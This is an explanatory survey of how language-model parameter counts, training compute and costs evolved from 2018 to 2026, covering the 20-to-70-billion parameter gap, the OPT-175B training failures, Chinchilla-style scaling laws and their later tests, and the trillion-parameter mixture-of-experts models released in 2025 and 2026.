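Villalobos and colleagues measured how model size grew across 238 notable systems, including ones for vision and games. A system counted as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, or if the system was historically important, set a benchmark record or was put to important use. They took the largest model from each paper and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size against date. The slope of each line is a growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

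| Systems | Number | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, under 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, over 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | no trend | 0.00 |

A rate of 0.9 means that models grew about eightfold a year after 2018, compared with about 25% a year before. But R², the share of the variation in size that the date accounts for, is less than a third after 2018, and the rate depends on how one groups the models. GPT-3 was ten times larger than the language models before it, and a group of similarly large models followed. A single line through the smaller and larger models is steep largely because of that jump. Among the 27 models above 70 billion parameters, size did not rise with time.

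Villalobos and colleagues warn that splitting so few systems by both date and size risks overfitting. Their estimate for the largest models ranges from shrinking by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year to growing by 0.2, so the data can't exclude growth of about 60% a year. The record still rose from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to PaLM's 540 billion in just under two years, but most new models above 70 billion were about as large as GPT-3 or up to 60% larger. Removing GShard and Switch, which came early and had very high parameter counts, flattens the slight downward slope among the large language models.

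### The parameter gap

Few developers published a model of between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Derek Jones, who first pointed out this parameter gap, had noticed it by eye, so Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could produce it:

1. Fit the line log(size) = β·t + ε to the real data, where β is the slope, t is the date and ε is random noise from a normal distribution.
2. For each of the 238 real dates, draw a made-up size from the line plus noise.
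3. Find the widest empty range of sizes that has at least ten systems on either side.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and compare these ranges with the real gap.

The estimated probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000. That figure looks too precise, because 10,000 runs can hardly measure anything rarer than 1 in 10,000. The evidence is also much weaker for language models alone, where the probability was 2%, based on 71 models, 12 of them above the gap. Someone had already noticed the gap before anyone tested it, so a 2% result is suggestive at most. The test can also reject only its own assumption of one steady trend with evenly scattered noise. A sudden jump by one developer would break that assumption even if there were nothing special about 20 to 70 billion parameters.

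Some models did fall in the gap. Anthropic had trained one with 52 billion parameters, but it did not meet the criteria for notability. Naver trained a HyperCLOVA with 39 billion, Google a PaLM with 62 billion, and Meta versions of OPT with 30 and 66 billion, but the survey counted only the largest model in each paper. Kim and colleagues chose the 39-billion size because OpenAI had tested nothing between 13 and 175 billion. Its score on Korean reading comprehension was 83.8, between the 82.1 of their 13-billion model and the 84.9 of their 82-billion one. Models of this size worked, so the gap must be due to what developers chose to build.

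Jones suggested that at about 50 billion parameters, a purpose-built supercomputer became cheaper than rented cloud machines. BigScience and some Chinese teams used supercomputers, but most developers on both sides of the gap used Google's TPUs or Nvidia cards, which anyone could rent.

Memory limits are a better explanation for why there were few models of around 30 billion parameters. With the splitting methods of the time, the 8 to 16 cards in one server could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, engineers had to split the model across servers, which took a lot of new code and expertise. Once they had done that work, larger models trained more efficiently, so a model of 30 billion parameters did not justify the effort. Villalobos and colleagues are confident that this threshold exists. However, the practitioners they wrote to did not describe it as a major factor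 in choosing a model's size, and nobody had measured whether the extra work was large enough to matter.

Running a finished model involves a similar threshold, since one card could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion with GPT-NeoX-20B. However, a model is easier to split across cards for running than for training, because running it only passes information forwards. Meta and BigScience also wanted to make large models widely available, but still chose about 175 billion parameters, even though OPT-175B needs 16 cards to run.

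Unequal budgets can't explain why companies, like everyone else, built so few models in the gap between small and large. If budgets were the cause, rich companies would be above the gap and everyone else below it. Companies trained most of the largest models, but they also trained many small ones.

Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for competition with GPT-3 as the cause of the gap. They argue that developers have an incentive to build the cheapest model that beats the existing ones. After May 2020, anyone who wanted a record in general text generation had to match GPT-3's size or find a better method. Nearly all the models above the gap set such records in English, Chinese or Korean. Those below it were mostly for other purposes, such as Arabic text, Japanese dialogue or trying out a new algorithm. However, this explanation implies a gap after every large jump in size, and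 none followed word2vec, a 2013 system for producing word vectors that was also ten times larger than its predecessors. Scaling laws and the much higher cost of training might explain the difference, but these are after-the-fact additions to the explanation.

The gap narrowed from a full order of magnitude in 2020 to about half of one by 2022, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to disappear within a couple of years. It did so once developers began training smaller models on more text.

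### Chips, weeks and money

Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had over 10 TB of training state. Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16, because they also kept a 32-bit copy of the gradients. They combined tensor parallelism over the eight cards in a server with pipeline parallelism over 35 servers, so one copy of the model filled 280 cards. Microsoft and Nvidia ran several copies in parallel.

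Because a pipeline leaves cards idle at the start and end of each batch, the share of time in which they do useful work, with M pieces per batch and P servers, is

M / (M + P − 1)

The 280 servers held 8 copies, each of which processed 240 of the 1,920 texts in a batch. If the texts went through one at a time, the share was 240/274, or 88%. With 420 servers and 12 copies, each copy processed only 160 texts, and the share fell to 160/194, or 82%. The measured speed per card fell by 10%, from 126 to 113 trillion FLOP per second, and the formula accounts for a little over half of that loss.

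The table gives the scale of four training runs. The cost estimates are based on $2 to $4 per chip-hour, roughly what cloud providers charged at the time.

| Model | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | 384 Nvidia A100 | about 3.5 months | 1.1 million | $2 million to $4 million |
| OPT-175B | 992 Nvidia A100 | about 8 weeks | 1.3 million | $3 million to $5 million |
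| Megatron-Turing NLG | 3,360 Nvidia A100 | about 5 weeks | 2.8 million | $6 million to $11 million |
| Gopher | 4,096 Google TPUv3 | 5.5 weeks | 3.8 million | $8 million to $15 million |

The duration for Megatron-Turing NLG is calculated from its training speed on 420 servers, which processed a batch of 3.9 million tokens in 44.4 seconds, and would be longer on fewer servers. BLOOM's cost estimate is the easiest to check because French research agencies supplied its computing time through a grant worth about €3 million. The cost estimates exclude staff, data collection, smaller trial models and abandoned attempts. A company that owns its chips would also pay less than the rental price. Training Gopher emitted an estimated 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, somewhat more than a passenger jet's round trip from London to New York.

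### Failures in the OPT-175B run

Meta published a 114-page logbook in which the on-call engineers recorded what went wrong while training OPT-175B. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months. Each time, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty servers, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 servers and estimate that the run also restarted itself more than 70 times, for a total of nearly two restarts a day. The worst stretch had over 40 interruptions in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

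Training OPT-175B was unstable. Several times the loss suddenly shot up, and Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. They had to choose these restart points carefully, because warning signs appeared in the final layer's activations before the loss rose. They also limited the size of the gradients more strictly. At one point they replaced the Adam algorithm with a simpler one, but learning soon stalled and they changed back.

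Training OPT-175B took 4.3×10²³ FLOP, which the GPUs could have done in about 33 days at the top speed Meta reported. It took 56 to 63 days, so *OPT-175B* calculates that the system was working 52% to 59% of the time. The true share may be higher, since the GPUs probably did not run at top speed throughout.

Failures become more frequent with more GPUs. *BLOOM* (2022) records one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, and hardware caused 78% of the failures.

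### Who could train and study these models

Zhang and colleagues wrote that full access to the largest models was "limited to only a few highly resourced labs". Companies built almost all the models above the gap. A university group with one server of eight A100 cards would have needed about 15 years to provide the 1.1 million card-hours used to train BLOOM. The largest open volunteer effort, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, used 96 cards.

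Two projects tried to make large models more widely available. Meta let anyone download OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry access to OPT-175B on request. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay and released the parameters. The releases helped people study large models more than they helped them train one. BLOOM was as large as GPT-3, and producing it two years later still took a national supercomputer, a dedicated grant and a support team. When new scaling laws that favoured more text appeared partway through the project, the team trained the model on an extra 25 billion tokens of repeated data.

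Training has since become far more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, a rate that multiplies them by more than 500 in five years. Costs have risen more slowly than compute mostly because computing has become cheaper. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives an improvement in compute per dollar of about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 49% annual rise in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI finds since 2023.

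Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute at fourfold to sixfold a year. It lists the 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and 200 times as much as PaLM. From GPT-3 in 2020 to PaLM in 2022, the record in the table grew only about threefold a year, slower than the average since. Developers of the newest models rarely publish their compute, so there may be larger runs than Grok 4's.

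### What people expected in 2021

In 2021 many people extrapolated the growth in parameter counts. In October, Julien Simon of Hugging Face wrote that the largest language models had been growing tenfold a year, and asked whether this was a new Moore's law (the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). In August, Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip maker Cerebras, had told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The number spread widely, often in a picture showing GPT-3 as a small dot beside a huge circle for GPT-4.

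Growth in parameter counts had already begun to slow. Quintin Pope remarked in *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post of August 2021, that earlier trends implied a successor to GPT-3 with at least ten times the parameters. Jurassic-1 had only 3 billion more than GPT-3. Two months later Megatron-Turing NLG set the record for a dense model with 530 billion parameters, also below the earlier trend. Tenfold growth a year from GPT-3 would have given 4.6 trillion by October 2021. GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, so a fairer projection leaves it out. Parameter counts grew almost 14-fold a year from ELMo in February 2018 to Turing-NLG in February 2020. Growth at that rate would have given 1.3 trillion by October 2021, two and a half times the size of Megatron-Turing NLG.

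A dense model of 100 trillion parameters looked impractical to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would fill 20,000 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, before storing any activations. Training it on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times as much as Megatron-Turing NLG. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even a model of 10 trillion parameters would probably require slower memory outside the GPUs, larger supercomputers, or several supercomputers linked together.

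Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the 100-trillion-parameter figure in January 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 that March without giving its size. Developers did reach 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute within a few years, but they trained on much more text than the 2021 forecasts had assumed.

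## 2022 to 2024: smaller models trained on more data

In March 2022, a month before Google published PaLM, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that most large language models were too big for the compute used to train them, and that smaller models trained on more text would have performed better for the same compute. Developers followed this advice and then used far more text for a model of a given size than the paper recommended, because a smaller model is also cheaper to run. By the end of 2024 the leading models were probably smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

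### Three ways to find the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know which combination of parameters N and tokens D gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute C. They estimated it in three ways:

1. Train models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time. For any amount of compute, read off the training curves which size had reached the lowest loss.
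2. Fix nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and spend each one on models of many sizes, giving the smaller models more text. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, and the best size is at the bottom.
3. Fit one formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculate the best size from it.

The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, D. The best fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

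Gopher, DeepMind's own model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.25, so too little text hurt it far more than too few parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes about the same compute to train, and its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16. The total is almost 0.06 lower, which means a perplexity 5% to 6% lower.

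All three methods gave similar growth rates, which differ sharply from those of Kaplan and colleagues in 2020:

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues' law called for a model five times larger. By the training-curve method, models of 1 billion to 67 billion parameters do best with 20 to 22 tokens per parameter, and 20 became the rule of thumb.

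### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's compute, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute as 5.63×10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.46×10²³ for Gopher. The scores below are percentages.

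| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 | |
| RACE (English exam questions, hard set) | 82.3 | 71.6 | different prompt |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, 64 examples) | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (64 examples) | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
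| Winogrande (pronouns) | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and took about 50% more compute to train, on three of the four common-sense tests that have scores for both models. On TriviaQA, Chinchilla narrowly beat GPT-3 with 40% as many parameters. GPT-3's quiz scores had suggested that models need more parameters to recall more facts, but Chinchilla's result shows that the amount of training text matters too.

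Some of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher probably comes from its slightly different tokeniser, different mix of text and improved version of the Adam algorithm. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a somewhat bigger drop than the formula predicts, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to have included the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale, and saw signs that their law still overestimated the best model size for very large compute budgets.

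### Why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on a schedule meant for a very long run and used the loss at earlier points to estimate the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than it would have been on a schedule that fitted the shorter run, and short training looked worse than it is.

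This turned out to explain only a small part of the discrepancy. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result on models of up to 901 million parameters, then made one correction at a time. The table gives the exponent *a* in "the best size grows as C^a" after each correction, for one of their two collections of web text. The results for the other were nearly the same.

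| Change, on top of those above it | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| None: Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model, and stop lowering the learning rate | 0.50 |

The 0.84 corresponds to 0.88 in Kaplan and colleagues' raw results. Their 0.73 already included a correction for batches that were too large for small models.

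The final layer turns the model's last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It is a tiny share of a large model but most of a very small one, so leaving it out of the compute count greatly understated the compute that small models used. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero, of 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that was as much text as a model should have seen in its whole run, so small models needed extra text just to get through the warm-up. After that, the best amount of text grew only slowly with compute, which made it look as though nearly all additional compute should go into model size.

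*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a related explanation by simulating Hoffmann and colleagues' study with only small models and with embeddings left out of the parameter count, which gives a result close to Kaplan and colleagues'. In both explanations, the discrepancy comes from effects that are large in small models and vanish in big ones. Extrapolating from small models to GPT-3's size wrongly carried those effects over.

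### GPT-3's budget under the new rule

Substituting D = 20·N into C = 6·N·D gives C = 120·N², so the best size is

N = √(C / 120)

GPT-3 took 3.14×10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 120 gives 2.6×10²¹, and the square root is about 51 billion parameters, which calls for 1.02 trillion tokens.

| How to spend GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues' law | 450 billion | 120 billion | 0.3 |
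| What OpenAI did | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 20 |

The smaller model would take up about 100 GB instead of GPT-3's 350 GB and need 30% as much arithmetic for each token it generates. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, its loss would be about 0.04 lower than GPT-3's. To train it, OpenAI would have needed more than twice the 410 billion tokens of web text it had filtered.

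At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.5 trillion training tokens and 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, almost twelve times the compute used to train GPT-3. This rule is only approximate, since Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens for a model of this size in one place and 4.2 trillion in another. They thought a dense model with a trillion parameters was unlikely to be the best choice below about 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute developers reached around three years later.

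### Training past the optimum

The rule minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and it ignores the compute needed to run the model. For a model with N parameters, training takes 6·N FLOP per token and running takes 2·N. Once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it. A developer expecting heavy use does better to train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends, which takes more compute in training but less for each request.

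In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how much compute this saves. For a fixed loss, they found the model size and amount of training text that minimise total compute, 6·N·D + 2·N·S, where S is the number of tokens the model will process for users. If a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead cuts total compute by 17%. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the text saves 28%.

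Meta had already acted on this reasoning. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the four LLaMA models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens each and found that the smallest was still improving when training ended. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on far more tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
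| | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
| | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 210 |
| | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with a thirteenth of its parameters, though often narrowly. It scored 31.9% on Natural Questions, against 29.9% for GPT-3, and 79.2% on HellaSwag, against 78.9%. It also ran on a single graphics card.

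The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7×10²³ FLOP to train, slightly more than Chinchilla. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, it scored 69.4% on MMLU, compared with Chinchilla's 67.6%. By 2024, roughly the same compute could produce about the same score with a ninth of the parameters. Better text and training methods account for part of this, since by the scaling laws alone a model trained on far more text than is optimal for its size should have done worse than Chinchilla.

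Some researchers had suspected that a model below a certain size would eventually stop improving, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters and found no point at which improvement stopped, but they trained only the smallest, with 150 million parameters, on 10,000 tokens per parameter. At such extremes, the gains were also smaller than predicted by a formula fitted to ordinary training runs. Sardana and colleagues based their estimated savings of 17% and 28% on such a formula, so the real savings are probably lower.

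For its largest model, Meta did aim for the optimal size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test runs using up to 10²² FLOP, which Meta extrapolated to the 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters. In these tests, loss varied less with model size near the optimum as compute increased, so a developer with a large compute budget loses little performance by training a somewhat smaller model.

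### Later tests of the 20-to-1 rule

Llama 3 was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and the best ratio may change with compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is training compute. The ratio would stay constant if α and β were equal, but with their values of 0.34 and 0.28, it rises by about 25% for each tenfold increase in compute. That is hard to detect in small experiments, but the ratio nearly triples between 10²¹ FLOP and Llama 3's budget.

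Hoffmann and colleagues reported that one exponent in their scaling formula lay between 0.454 and 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, argues that this confidence interval is too narrow. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard parameter-counting formula. They refitted the law with three ways of counting parameters, using the replication's code, and each time still got about 20 training tokens per parameter, with almost no change as compute grew.

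The main challenge to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter came in June 2025, when Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a scaling law called Farseer in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 models and fitted a formula in which the benefit of extra text depends on model size. They estimate that 20 tokens per parameter is best only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and that the best ratio rises steadily beyond that. In predicting the results of larger runs, including one with 25 billion parameters, Farseer had an average error of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The higher ratios of recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which Li and colleagues also cite, are weak support because developers often exceed the optimum to make models cheaper to run.

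Two groups then reanalysed the Farseer data and reached different conclusions. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue from theory that α and β are both one third, which makes the best ratio a constant whose value depends on the text and the model's design. Their fit to the Farseer runs gives about 21. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, added 134 new runs and found that the Farseer law often predicted worse than Hoffmann and colleagues' simpler one. They got better predictions than either by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. In their analysis, the best ratio rises with compute in one set of runs and falls in the other. At the budgets of the largest models, their formula and Hoffmann and colleagues' give best ratios that differ a hundredfold, so small experiments can't settle the best ratio for a leading model.

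The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares three models trained on code, each with 5.36×10²¹ FLOP. The model with about 2.4 billion parameters, trained on 150 tokens per parameter, had a lower loss than those trained on 20 or 424 tokens per parameter.

### Distillation and reasoning

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) gives several reasons developers preferred smaller models, including the new scaling laws and the surge in demand after ChatGPT.

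Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, as DistilBERT had from BERT-base. A simple method is to train the small model on high-quality text written by the larger one. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to improve the two smaller Llama 3 models after pretraining. Erdil thought OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models too. If so, the models customers used in 2024 were smaller than the largest ones their developers had trained.

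Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made small size more valuable because smaller models generate text faster and more cheaply. Erdil uses the example of ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, so a 500-token answer requires 5,500 tokens. At 15 tokens per second, which is fast enough for someone reading along, the user would wait about six minutes. At 100 tokens per second, the wait would be less than one minute.

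Developers also spent more compute generating training text with existing models, which increased the total compute used to produce a model without requiring more parameters.

### Estimating size from price and speed

OpenAI did not publish a parameter count for GPT-4, and the leading commercial developers have mostly kept the sizes of their best models secret since. The usual figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion, is unconfirmed and comes from unofficial accounts that also describe a mixture-of-experts model. If so, the figure is the total for all the experts, only some of which process each token, and is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion.

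Outsiders can still see what a model costs and how fast it writes. Both depend on size, because the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Erdil compared these figures in December 2024:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, original version | $60 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 100 to 150 |
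| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Erdil then used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to calculate how cheaply and quickly a provider could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 cards at $3 an hour. To match GPT-4o's speed at its price, with some profit, the model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion and said could easily be off by a factor of two. By similar reasoning, he guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

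These guesses are uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4o depends on the rumoured size of GPT-4, so any error in that figure carries over. The profit margin is assumed, but a company can price a product low to win customers. Better software can also make a model faster without changing its size. The trend towards smaller models is more certain than the numbers, because the sizes of some open-weight models are known. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of benchmarks.

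### Erdil's two forecasts

If sizes had kept growing as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Erdil calculated, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. He did not expect the shrinking to continue either. The switch to new scaling laws could happen only once, and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. Better chips would make larger models affordable, and he expected larger models to gain more from long reasoning. He gave two probabilities:

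- 80% that most of the next generation, meaning models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4
- 60% that the largest sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years

Nobody outside the companies can determine whether the 80% forecast was correct. Claude 4 came out in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 4, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Outside estimates, including newer ones based on how accurately a model answers questions about obscure facts, have margins of error too wide for a close comparison.

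The 60% forecast runs until 2028. If the next generation was about as large as the rumoured GPT-4, the forecast would fail only if a leading model passed roughly 18 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is far below that at 2.8 trillion, but it is an open-weight model, and its size is weak evidence about the undisclosed sizes of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

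## 2025 to 2026: trillions of parameters and undisclosed sizes

Published parameter counts began to rise again at the end of 2024, and nearly all the growth came from mixture-of-experts models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, in December 2024. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in July 2026. Each model uses 4% to 6% of its parameters for any one token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the sizes of their leading models, and outside estimates for GPT-5.5 have ranged from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters.

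### Open-weight models

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total ÷ active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
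| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688 | 33 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 or 748 | 8 or 16 | 35 to 94 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1,000 | 49 | 20 |

When Moonshot announced K3 on its Kimi website, it called K3 the first open model of its size and said Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Within days, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news explainer from 华尔街见闻. The open models that DeepSeek and Mistral have released since then are smaller.

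Mistral Large 4 is the only model in the table from outside Asia. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell cards in its own data centres. Mistral released the weights at the end of October, after three more weeks of training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

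Training these models took less compute than their total parameter counts suggest, because N in the compute formula 6·N·D counts only the parameters active for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), which comes to about 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 2.5×10²⁴ that Google used for PaLM in 2022. K2 has nearly twice as many parameters as PaLM but uses a seventeenth as many per token, so Moonshot could train it on twenty times as much text with similar compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or about 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.

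Some developers increased the total parameter count without increasing the active count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, part of a government programme, with 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version. Its active count stayed at 33 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to reduce the extra memory that a larger total takes, which is to store the experts' parameters in 4 bits each. At that precision, V4-Pro takes up a little over 800 GB, about 2.3 times as much as GPT-3 did at 16 bits, though it has nine times as many parameters.

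Training a model like K3 still requires a large cluster. At 16 bits each, one copy of its parameters takes up 5.56 TB. At the older standard of 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would take up about 44 TB, enough to fill the memory of more than 550 cards with 80 GB each. Clusters could already hold a trillion parameters in 2021, when Nvidia ran training steps for a dense model of that size on 3,072 cards, according to 华尔街见闻.

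### What the two counts leave out

The number of active parameters can be hard to estimate even for an open model. K3 has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them. Before Moonshot published its technical report, outsiders estimated 50 billion active parameters, the figure given in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This equals K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters multiplied by 16/896. Moonshot's own count is 104 billion.

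The difference comes from parameters that every token uses, such as those in the attention layers. Suppose K3 has A of these always-active parameters and E parameters in its 896 experts. Then, in billions:

- A + E = 2,780
- A + E·(16/896) = 104.2

Solving the two equations gives E ≈ 2,725 and A ≈ 55. About 2% of K3's parameters are always active, but they make up more than half of the parameters that process a given token.

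DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two possible total parameter counts and two possible active counts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model whose upper 20 layers take most of their information about earlier tokens from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens therefore don't need to go through the upper half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The difference matters because AI agents read far more tokens than they write.

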